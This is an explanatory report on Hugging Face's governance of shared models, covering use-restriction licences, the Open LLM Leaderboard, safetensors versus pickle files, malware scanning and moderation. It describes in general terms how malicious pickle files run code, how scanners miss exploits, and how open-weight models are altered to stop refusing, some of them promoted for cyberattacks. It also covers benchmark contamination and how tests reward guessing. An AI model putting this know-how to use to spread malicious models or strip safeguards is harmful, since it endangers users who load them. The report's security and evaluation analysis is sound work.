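Use restrictions spread quickly after BLOOM, partly because major developers adopted them. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, report that the share of models whose licences had such restrictions rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. In their own 2025 count, 12.1% of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on the Hub had these licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. They describe adoption as growing, which is true of the number of models, but the share has fallen a good deal if the two counts are comparable.

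The pattern is similar among the most popular models. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of 500 and found that 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids. For 89 of these, the policy was in a custom licence. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. Another 307 models (61.4%) had permissive licences without use limits, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the similar MIT licence.

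The permissive group includes nearly all of Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy, but only on its website. Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would almost double the share of models with a policy, to about 40%, but many Qwen users have probably never heard of it.

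The main policies overlap a lot. All five that Chae and colleagues compared forbid illegal use, harm to others and deception, and they differ mainly in what they add:

| Model | Where the rules are | Some additional rules | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Custom licence | Failing to disclose required information | Termination |
| Gemma | Separate policy within the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Restricted use |
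| DeepSeek | Custom licence | Military use, automated decisions | Restricted use |
| Qwen | Website only | High-risk uses, protection of minors | Warnings, removal |
| Stable Diffusion | RAIL | Medical and legal uses | Restricted use |

### Whether the restrictions hold up

The longest-running objection is that these licences are not open source. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition bars a licence from discriminating against any field of use. The RAIL Initiative accepts this in its FAQ, but still calls its less restrictive licences "open" because they allow free reuse, modification and sale. The Free Software Foundation also objects to the restrictions themselves. In April 2026 it called RAILs "nonfree and unethical", arguing that people who want software to reduce injustice should oppose limits on its use, according to a summary by wxie (2026), in *RAIL*.

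The GNU General Public License (GPL), a common open-source licence, forbids developers from adding restrictions when they pass on a work, while a RAIL requires them to add some. A developer who merges material under both licences into one work may therefore have no lawful way to release it. Putting a use policy next to an ordinary open-source licence, as Alibaba does, doesn't solve the problem either. Chae and colleagues argue that the rights Apache 2.0 grants are too broad to allow a separate list of forbidden uses.

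A model's developer may also have no copyright to license. A copyright licence has force because copying a protected work without permission is illegal. But copyright requires a human author, and software sets a model's weights during training. No court has settled the question, but Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify. If weights don't qualify, copyright law would not stop the clinic from copying the model, whatever the licence's terms.

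The developer could then rely on contract law, but a contract binds only people who have agreed to it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could read by following a link but never had to accept. Gating a model so that users must accept the terms first would deal with this, and Chae and colleagues recommend steps of this kind. Gating would bind the charity in the example but not the clinic, which got its model from the student's page and accepted different terms.

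Even a valid licence needs someone to check that people obey it. McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, describe the tools for this as "severely lacking". Scanning software can detect that a program uses a restricted model, but usually not what the program's users do with it. BLOOM's licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and includes a request that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms give BigScience no technical control over a copy on someone else's computer. A later RAIL dropped the request to update after users worried about the cost. The RAIL Initiative is not set up to police anyone, since its steering committee consists of academic volunteers, according to the technology news site Slashdot.

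Defenders of these licences mostly accept that lawsuits will be rare. The RAIL Initiative describes a licence as the developer's statement of how people should use the model. If someone ignores it, the developer can contact them, then ask the hub to take the offending model down, and go to court only as a last resort. Chae and colleagues likewise argue that a use policy can set shared expectations even where nobody can enforce it in court. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can deter people who have something to lose, although he suspects some developers choose these licences mainly to feel better about releasing their work. There is no good evidence on how such rules affect misuse, which Chae and colleagues list as a question for future research.

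The defence works better for the pass-on clause than for the list of forbidden uses. BigScience might never learn of the clinic's app, but the student's mistake is on a public web page, where anyone can see and report it. Software could catch many such cases. If an uploader names the parent model, a hub could compare the two licences and warn of a conflict before the new model goes public. In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype, LicenseRec, that compares the licences of models and applications in this way. For 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications, it could suggest a licence that met all the upstream terms. But a year later they still knew of no tool that could automatically check licences along a whole chain from dataset to application.

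## The Open LLM Leaderboard and the shared code behind it

From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight language models by their scores on the same tests. Anyone could enter a model for free, and Hugging Face supplied the computing power. The company's evaluation team says on its *OpenEvals* page that it scored more than 11,000 models. The leaderboard gave developers a fair way to compare results, which they had lacked, but the tests covered almost nothing about safety, and competition for rank also caused problems.

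### What the harness does

The scores came from the LM Evaluation Harness, free software from EleutherAI, a research group that began in 2020 as volunteers on the chat service Discord. Two teams that use the harness get comparable numbers if they keep four things the same:

- The task file identifies the questions and the settings for running them.
- The prompt is the exact text that the model receives, including any sample questions with answers.
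- The scoring rule decides whether an output counts as correct.
- The version number fixes the code, since the maintainers sometimes change how a test works.

In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower scores on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face staff investigated, and explained the gap in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Three programs in common use asked the same questions but scored the answers differently:

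- The original program, by the test's creators at Berkeley, checked which of the letters A, B, C and D the model considered most probable.
- HELM, from Stanford, had the model write its answer and accepted only the correct letter.
- The harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the full answers, meaning each letter plus the text after it.

Suppose the correct answer is C, but the word the model would most likely write next is "Zygote". If C is the most probable of the four letters, the model gets the point under the original program and loses it under HELM. The differences were large enough to change the ranking:

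| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B in the first two columns and loses to it in the third. Except under the harness, GPT-NeoX-20B scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

A contributor known as ollmer updated the harness's version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face began retesting every model. The update fixed one test in one harness, but more than two dozen harnesses now exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and scores on supposedly identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

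### Who paid for the code and the computing

EleutherAI set up a nonprofit institute in 2023, with backers that included Hugging Face, Stability AI and Canva. The backers supported the whole organisation, so their donations aren't a measure of what the harness costs to maintain. Some of the upkeep came as staff time. In 2024, for example, Hugging Face employees worked with Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI to update the harness, and spent a couple of weeks checking its tests by hand. Like the large user in the earlier example of a $150,000 testing tool, Hugging Face relied on the harness enough to help pay for it.

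The leaderboard started as a side project. Clémentine Fourrier, its lead maintainer, gave its history in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. Hugging Face's reinforcement learning team had tried to compare its results with those in published papers, but couldn't reproduce the papers' scores. It tested some models itself and put the results online. About six weeks later, the company handed the project to Fourrier and her colleague Nathan Habib. In the ten months to June 2024, the leaderboard had more than 2 million visitors.

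Hugging Face ran the tests on what it called the "spare cycles" of its research cluster, meaning computers that other projects weren't using. This kept the cost down, but the leaderboard's tests had to wait whenever other projects needed the computers. In the June 2024 discussion *is everything good with the benchmark?*, a user had been waiting nine days for a result, and the maintainers replied that the cluster was "super full". In January 2025, the user T145 asked about another backlog in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?* and got much the same answer.

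Staff time was also short. In 2024 the Hugging Face team told users it was "stretched quite thin" and hoped to hire an intern. It had paused discussions about cheating while it released another testing tool.

### Why Hugging Face replaced every test

In June 2024 Hugging Face released a second version of the leaderboard with six new tests. It gave three reasons for the change in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

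First, the old tests had become too easy. The best models had reached human-level scores on several of them, which made those models hard to tell apart.

Some tests also contained mistakes. Fourrier pointed out that people score only 80-something per cent on MMLU partly because some of the official answers are wrong. A model that scores well above that has probably learned those wrong answers.

The third reason was contamination, which happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Hugging Face found that some fine-tuning datasets included material from the maths test GSM8K and from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

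Contamination can be accidental. A developer who merges several models may not know that one of them was trained on the test questions, and Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models tend to have inflated scores. Some models at the top of the first leaderboard had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. If a developer keeps the variant that scores best after each round, the model will gradually get better at that particular test, even if no questions leak.

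When the leaderboard adopted the new tests, some models moved up or down by as many as 50 places. Latent Space thinks the most likely reasons are contamination and tuning to the old tests.

The new tests were harder, and covered expert-level science, competition maths, long logic puzzles, general knowledge, mixed reasoning tasks and the ability to follow exact instructions. Hugging Face also changed how it combined the scores. A model that guesses at random gets 50% on a test with two choices and 10% on a test with ten, so raw scores from different tests don't mean the same thing. The second version rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

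$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* guide gives an example for GPQA, a science test with four choices per question. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 100 × (0.6 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 46.67. Any raw score below 0.25, the score expected from guessing, becomes 0.

Rescaling can change which model wins. Suppose one model scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two choices, while another scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But both do about as well as guessing on the two-choice test, and after rescaling the second model leads 5 to 2.

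The formula also depends on the correct score for random guessing. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic noticed that Hugging Face had assumed ten choices for every question in the general knowledge test, when about 17% of the questions had fewer. The maintainers agreed. This kind of error has little effect on how models rank on that test, but it changes how much the test counts towards the overall average.

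The maths test had a more serious fault. The software had rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, according to the newsletter article *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. In February 2025, when the leaderboard's second version had been running for about eight months, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions. The average maths result rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

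### What the tests measured about safety

The leaderboard's first version had one test related to safety, TruthfulQA, and the second had none. Neither version tested whether a model would help someone make a weapon, reveal private information or treat groups of people differently, so a model with no safeguards could rank first.

The second version even discouraged models from expressing uncertainty, because its tests generally gave no credit for answering "I don't know", as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a four-choice test. If it guesses on the other 40, it will get about 10 of them right and score 70%, which rescales to 60. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it will score 60%, which rescales to 46.67. The formula corrects for lucky guesses by assuming that every model guesses, so a model that doesn't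 guess loses more than 13 points.

*Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness* describes two safety leaderboards that other organisations have run on the Hub. One, the Enterprise Scenarios Leaderboard, came from Patronus, a startup that sells AI testing. It measured how often a model gave toxic answers or leaked confidential information, how accurately it answered questions about finance, law and customer support, and how well it handled creative writing. Models were ranked by their average score, so a good score on finance could offset a poor one on leaking confidential information, although users could also sort by a single test.

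The other, the Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard, was much closer to a real safety ranking. It came from university researchers at the Secure Learning Lab and used their DecodingTrust tests, which cover eight areas, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and resistance to hostile prompts.

Neither was on the list of leaderboards worth following that Hugging Face employee burtenshaw posted in March 2025. This is only weak evidence that they had fallen out of use, but upkeep is a common problem for such projects. In a comment on Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), a researcher who works on a test of planning ability wrote that many valuable tests fade away because their creators lack the resources to maintain a leaderboard.

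### What ranking rewards

A high rank could be worth a lot of money. Fourrier said startups sometimes wrote to thank her team because their place on the leaderboard had helped them raise funding. A careful section on risks in the model card earned no points on the leaderboard and might have put an investor off.

*Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) examined whether higher-scoring models were less likely to document their risks, using 789 entrants to the first version of the leaderboard. About 8.7% of them documented risks. After controlling for a model's size, its developer's team and other features, an average score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53.4% lower odds of documentation. From a starting rate of 8.7%, that would be a drop to about 4.3%.

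The size of this effect is uncertain. If the 8.7% rate also holds for the 789 models, only about 70 of them documented any risks. The analysis used 24 variables, so it would have had about three such models per variable, while a common rule of thumb is ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Many high scorers were experimental merges, whose makers might not have written about risks anyway.

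Entrants as a group documented risks more often than the rest of the Hub, where only 2.2% of usable models did. The study's findings fit the explanation that developers put their effort into what the ranking counts, but they don't show that entering a leaderboard makes developers careless. Hugging Face could have used that incentive to improve risk documentation. The leaderboard's maintainers had already begun asking entrants for a licence and labelling merged models, and they could have asked for a section on risks as well.

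Large companies respond to rankings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a separate leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It found that a few favoured companies could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each one's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high.

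### Why the leaderboard closed

Hugging Face stopped accepting models for the Open LLM Leaderboard on 13 March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a thesis that analyses the leaderboard's results. The maintainers said the tests had become obsolete because they didn't measure newer models' ability to reason at length or act as agents.

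This is true, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2024 Fourrier already expected the new tests to wear out and said the answer would be a third version. Tests of agents usually take more computing than multiple-choice questions, and the team was already struggling to find enough for the second version. Burtenshaw seemed to hint at this in a post the day after the closure, welcoming the many leaderboards that other groups run because "we share the load" instead of relying on one company.

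One user replied angrily that people who train models at home had lost the only place where they could compare their work with everyone else's. The user suggested charging for tests of large models, since those cost the most to run. The user thought the specialised leaderboards on burtenshaw's list were no substitute, because they mostly covered models from established companies.

### How the Hub handles scores in 2026

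Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 to replace the leaderboard. The Hub now collects scores from whoever has run a test and paid to run it, and Hugging Face no longer tests every model itself.

A test's creators upload its questions as a dataset, with a file that specifies how to run the test. The file uses the format of Inspect AI, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Hugging Face must approve the dataset before it becomes an official benchmark. The dataset's page then displays a leaderboard.

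Each model's scores are in small text files in its own repository. A file needs only the name of the dataset, the task and the score. The model's developer can add one directly, and anyone else can propose one through a pull request, which is a suggested change that others can see and discuss. The score appears on the model's page even before the developer accepts it. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* guide, a score can have four badges:

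| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified | The test ran on Hugging Face's own Jobs service, using Inspect AI |
| Community | An outsider submitted the score and the developer hasn't accepted it |
| Leaderboard | The score links to the benchmark's page |
| Source | The score links to test logs or another source |

Say a university tests a company's model on GPQA and gets 52%, while the company reports 61%. The university can open a pull request with its own score and a link to its logs. Readers can compare the two scores and argue about them in the discussion thread. But the company can close the request or hide the score. The Hub keeps a history of changes, though few visitors are likely to look through it.

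The verified badge shows that a test really ran, but the model may have seen the questions beforehand. Hugging Face admits that the new system won't stop developers from training on test questions, but hopes that publishing who ran each test, and how, will make the problem easier to see. The first official benchmarks were again about knowledge, maths and science, not safety.

A separate database makes it harder to hide a score. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh, launched Every Eval Ever in the same month. It records each result in a standard format, including who ran the test and with what settings. By June 2026 it held about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The coalition's software can copy results for four benchmarks to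 the Hub, and flags any that conflict with a score already there. If a developer hides the copy on the model's page, the original stays in the database.

The coalition estimates that repeating all these tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is at most a few dollars per result, so many users could afford to test a single model. Testing every model under the same conditions, as Hugging Face did for two years, costs much more, and nobody has taken over that work.

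## Safetensors and the scanning of uploaded files

Opening a model from a hub used to be about as risky as running a stranger's program. In 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format that can store a model's weights but no program code. Few popular new models now use the older format, so safetensors is the most widely followed of the standards described so far.

### How a model file can run code

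Most AI developers work in the programming language Python, which has a built-in tool called pickle for saving data to a file. PyTorch, a leading framework for building models, uses pickle to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries them out when someone opens the file. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a list or adding numbers to it. But an instruction can also call almost any function on the computer, including one that deletes files or sends them to someone else.

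An attacker can add an instruction to a working model, and the user may not notice. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *PickleBall* that people have publicised this danger since 2011, and that malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have stolen passwords and given outsiders remote control of computers. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that three months of scans on a copy of the Hub at the Chinese company Ant Group found 91 malicious models, 76 of which used pickle or a variant of it.

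Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that carries out only approved instructions. However, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the 1,426 popular repositories they checked, all of which offered only pickle files, had a model that this loader would not load. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load.

### What a safetensors file contains

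Safetensors files leave out those instructions. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header and then the model's numbers. The numbers are stored in tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions. The header is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file.

Suppose a tiny model has a 2-by-2 tensor called "weight" and a tensor of two numbers called "bias". The header would be:

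```json
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[16,24]}}
```

"F32" means that each number takes up 32 bits, or 4 bytes. The whole file is 152 bytes long:

| Size | Contents |
|---|---|
| 8 bytes | The number 120, which is the length of the header |
| 120 bytes | The header |
| 16 bytes | The four numbers in "weight" |
| 8 bytes | The two numbers in "bias" |

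A program loading a safetensors file can check that four 4-byte numbers fill positions 0 to 16, and that the file ends where the last tensor does. It then copies the numbers into memory. If an attacker typed a command into the header as a tensor's name, the program would treat it as a name and wouldn't run it.

The drawback of safetensors is that the file doesn't describe how the tensors fit together. For common designs, the user's own software already has that information. Developers of unusual models often put Python code in the repository next to the weights, and the user has to agree to run it, which brings back the risk of malicious code that safetensors removed from the weights file.

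### The audit and who paid for it

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format, and the Python download tracker pepy.tech lists Nicolas Patry as the library's author on its *safetensors* page. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library in March 2023. EleutherAI's announcement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, says Hugging Face ordered the audit in close collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), the auditors' report, names EleutherAI as the client. The announcement doesn't give the price or each organisation's share.

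The job took two consultants one week. They found ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high. One medium-severity problem was that a file could carry extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could use this to build a file that one program would read as a harmless model and another would read as a model with a backdoor. Hugging Face changed the library to reject such files. By late April it had resolved nine of the ten problems. It left the tenth, a minor problem with empty tensors, unfixed because the fix would have broken compatibility with models from PyTorch and other libraries.

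Hugging Face's tool for converting old models had to open the pickle file first, so a malicious file could attack the converter. Hugging Face's fix, one of the nine, was only a warning that asked users to confirm they wanted to go ahead. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that attackers could use such a file to hijack the online version of the converter, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025).

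The auditors also advised Hugging Face to replace the JSON header eventually, because different programs can interpret the same JSON differently. Three years later the format still had one, and changing a format gets harder as more files and programs depend on it.

EleutherAI acknowledges that a one-week audit can't show that software has no flaws. But the audit was a small job for a library that people and automated systems have now downloaded 1.6 billion times, by pepy.tech's count. As with the evaluation harness, Hugging Face had enough at stake to help arrange the audit.

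### How safetensors became the default

Hugging Face's Transformers library at first preferred safetensors files if the user had installed the software to read them. After the audit, Hugging Face began including that software with Transformers and planned to make safetensors the default format for saving models a few months later. Other major programs for running models, such as vLLM, also support the format, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025).

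For older models, Hugging Face built a bot that makes a safetensors copy and offers it to the model's owner in a pull request. Anyone can ask the bot to convert any public model. Casey and colleagues looked at 43,596 of these requests in 2024 and found that owners had accepted only 13.9%, while 83.5% were still open. In a few discussions, developers reported that the converted model crashed or performed worse. In a smaller sample of repositories that had added safetensors, 98.7% still had their old PyTorch files.

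The best recent studies count pickle files rather than safetensors files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, including 21% that had nothing else. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

The real decline is smaller than those figures suggest, because the first study included old models and the second didn't. The other new models don't all use safetensors, since many compressed language models use GGUF, another format that stores data without instructions. Safer formats may also be less common among obscure models, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes their adoption as low.

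Hugging Face contributed safetensors to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's website. The foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, so Nvidia wouldn't get them by buying Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the company's two core maintainers will continue to lead the project day to day. Outsiders now have a documented way to become maintainers, but the project still relies heavily on Hugging Face's staff.

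### What a "safe" label means

The Hub still accepts pickle files, so it scans uploads with several tools:

- ClamAV looks for known malware of any kind.
- PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file would call and flags suspicious ones.
- TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys that the uploader left in by mistake.
- Scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog look for attacks specific to model files.

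The Hub displays the most serious result as the file's overall label. Qin and colleagues found labels for 8,859 pickle files in their sample of new, popular repositories. Of these, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

All 21 "unsafe" files turned out to be harmless. The researchers tested PickleScan on these and 685 other harmless files, and it wrongly flagged 177 of the 706, or 25%. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 pickle files are malicious and the scanner catches all of them. With a 25% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 2,500 harmless files, or 250 for each malicious one. Users who see that many false alarms may start ignoring the warnings.

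The scanners also miss some exploits. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues found flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving complete models (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025). With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded files that exploited these flaws. Two of the Skops files got a "safe" label because none of the scanners supported the format. Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a safer alternative to pickle. Its developers have since fixed the flaws.

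So a "safe" label means that no scanner reported a problem, even if no scanner could properly read the file. It also doesn't show that the model behaves well. The hospital-letter model that sometimes changed a patient's dose could easily be labelled "safe".

Many users seem to find scanning reassuring. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, a small sample drawn partly from social media, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub like Hugging Face. Respondents were also much more comfortable with Keras when its "safe mode" setting was on, although the researchers had found several ways around it. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

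### How other hubs compare

Hugging Face does more than its competitors. Digregorio and colleagues compared it with Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, and found documented scanning only on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues reached the same result for a different group of five hubs, based on their practices in October 2025. They also counted repositories with custom code that can run when a user loads the model:

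| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Documented checks on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automatic scans |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | No scanning |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | No scanning |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No scanning |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |

Some hubs may run scans without documenting them. The study may also have missed many models on ModelScope, because its total for that hub is only about half the number the hub reported in January 2026.

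The study doesn't show which hub has the safest code, because the ranking depends on the checking tool. Bandit, an automated checker, found problems in 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, 31.9% of OpenCSG's and 6.7% of ModelScope's. Semgrep, another checker, found them in 4.6%, 4.5% and 15.9% respectively, so ModelScope had the lowest rate on one test and the highest on the other. Most of Bandit's warnings were about a minor programming habit. A search for malware signatures mainly matched unusual file types and checks for virtual machines, which aren't clear signs of an attack.

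Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, PickleScan and similar tools on the repositories. The tools found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but they are designed mainly for examining model files. A model can therefore have safetensors weights and "safe" labels and still come with Python code that nobody has checked thoroughly.

### Why the format spread and good risk sections did not

Hugging Face promoted both safetensors and model cards, with very different results. Over 90% of the popular new repositories had no pickle files, but the model cards for many popular models still have no risk section or only a boilerplate one.

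Speed probably helped safetensors spread. EleutherAI said in 2023 that safetensors files generally loaded around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) found a much smaller gain, with 11 models loading 1.24 to 1.87 times faster than with pickle. The largest, an 18 GiB file, loaded about 6 seconds faster but took about 8 seconds longer to save. If 10,000 people each load that file once, they save about 17 hours, while the developer waits an extra 8 seconds to save it. In one discussion that Casey and colleagues read, a developer said the faster loading mattered more than the security. But speed can't be the whole explanation, since most owners ignored the bot's offer of a free conversion.

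There is better evidence that safetensors spread because software could apply it automatically. In the older repositories that Casey and colleagues studied, 95.7% of the changes that added safetensors files came from owners accepting the bot's conversions. Few owners had converted a model themselves, and most didn't accept a conversion when the bot offered one. Pickle became rare among popular new models, whose developers could get safetensors files by using the default settings. The newer models differ from the older ones in other ways, but model cards also improved most in the parts that software can fill in.

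Software can also check whether a file follows the standard by reading the first 8 bytes as a length and confirming that a valid JSON header of that length follows. This lets loading software choose the safetensors file when a repository has both kinds. Safetensors differs from model cards in what passing the check proves. A valid safetensors file has no instructions to run, but a card with all the right headings may have nothing useful under them. Ease of checking alone doesn't explain the difference, because a program can just as easily check whether a card has a risk section, and Hugging Face doesn't require one.

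## How Hugging Face decides which models to remove

Hugging Face usually acts on a model after someone complains about it. Its content policy forbids some models, such as those designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, but models don't need staff approval to go public. Neither licences nor malware scans take a model offline for what it is designed to do.

Hugging Face pays the staff who make the final decisions. Unpaid users, journalists and nonprofit researchers have found many of the worst cases, and the company has removed some of those models while leaving similar ones up.

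### What the policy forbids

The current policy dates from 10 April 2025 and was still in place in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the rules. Together with ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it shows that the policy bans:

- any sexual content involving minors;
- sexual content created without explicit consent;
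- private information about other people, published without their permission;
- content that infringes intellectual property or breaks the law.

The policy also bans content designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can restrict content that isn't on the list if developments in AI create new risks, and ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* points out that the company doesn't say in advance what that content might be.

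Moderators can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model can produce many different things, so they have to rely largely on its name, description and any sample images. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* gives this difficulty as the reason staff from several teams drafted the rules together.

Whether a model breaks the rules therefore depends largely on what it was "designed" to do. An image model that can produce a nude picture doesn't break them, but one built to produce nude pictures of a particular actress does. GitHub's rule for some of the same harms is broader. It bars projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the making of sexual images without consent, and considers how a project is set up and marketed.

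### What happens after a report

To report a model, a user opens a menu on its page, picks a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working or other) and describes the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, the report opens a public discussion on the model's page, where the uploader and other users can reply.

ConductAtlas lists the options the policy gives staff if they decide to act. They can ask the uploader to change the content, possibly by putting it behind a gate. They can also lower its ranking, add the "Not For All Audiences" warning tag, restrict how people interact with it, disable access to it, or remove it, and they can suspend or close the account. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action".

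An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email a complaint or go to a certified dispute body outside the company. Copyright complaints follow a more formal process. If the uploader files a valid counter-notice, the person who complained has 14 US business days to take legal action.

Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* (2024) counted 565 public reports in June 2024, 436 about models and 129 about datasets. The Hub had 774,384 public model and dataset repositories at the time, or about 1,400 for every report. Only 4% of participants in the model reports were affiliated with Hugging Face, and community members closed most of the reports without help from staff. In one typical case, a user asked for a missing "Not For All Audiences" tag and the owner replied, "Sorry, added".

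The article presents this as promising self-government, which is probably right for missing tags. But closing a report doesn't necessarily mean the problem was solved, especially if the model's uploader closed it. The count also covers only repositories that still existed, so it probably leaves out many of the serious cases, where Hugging Face had removed the whole repository. A low number of reports may also just mean that few people were looking for problems.

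Public reports work especially poorly for sexual images. A woman who finds a model built to generate nude images of her would have to report it by starting a public discussion on a page that people looking for such models visit.

### An early dispute over GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an EleutherAI language model on posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and other abuse. Kilcher had bots post the model's output on the board without telling its users, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name GPT-4chan.

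Hugging Face first kept the model up but switched off the browser demo, which made it harder for casual visitors to use. Chief executive Clément Delangue criticised the experiment with the bots but noted that the model's page carried a warning about its output. As complaints continued, the company disabled downloads too. Hundreds of researchers later signed a letter condemning how Kilcher had deployed the model.

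Kilcher's defenders said that nobody had shown any harm and that researchers could use the model to study hate speech. The model had also scored better than some well-known models on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions that the Open LLM Leaderboard later used. The critics' best evidence was about the bots, which Hugging Face didn't run and couldn't stop. The company could decide only whether to keep distributing the model, and it changed its mind within days.

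Later that year, Hugging Face launched a feature for flagging models and other content. The company now has a written policy and a list of measures it can take, but it had nothing comparable in 2022. It still has to decide what a model is for, and there have been many more cases since then.

### Models altered to stop refusing requests

People can alter an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests but keeps most of its other abilities. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reported that the Hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. That is about one in every 450 models. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it misses altered models without them, and it may include many near-identical copies.

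In early October Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. In November the same uploader still had other unrestricted models on the site. One of them came from the same parent model, and users could download it after accepting some conditions. Other uploaders had models on the site that they openly promoted for attacks, and one claimed to have tested its model on writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed the first model and not the others.

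The company's rule may be to remove only models whose uploaders advertise them for attacks. The policy's wording would support that, since a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. But such a rule mostly tests the description, so an uploader could delete the words "for cyberattacks" and publish the same file. Some of the models that Stokel-Walker found still online in November broke even this narrow rule.

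Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 6,500 tagged models would finish in about 27 working weeks. Delangue said in June that Hugging Face's revenue had passed an annual rate of $100 million.

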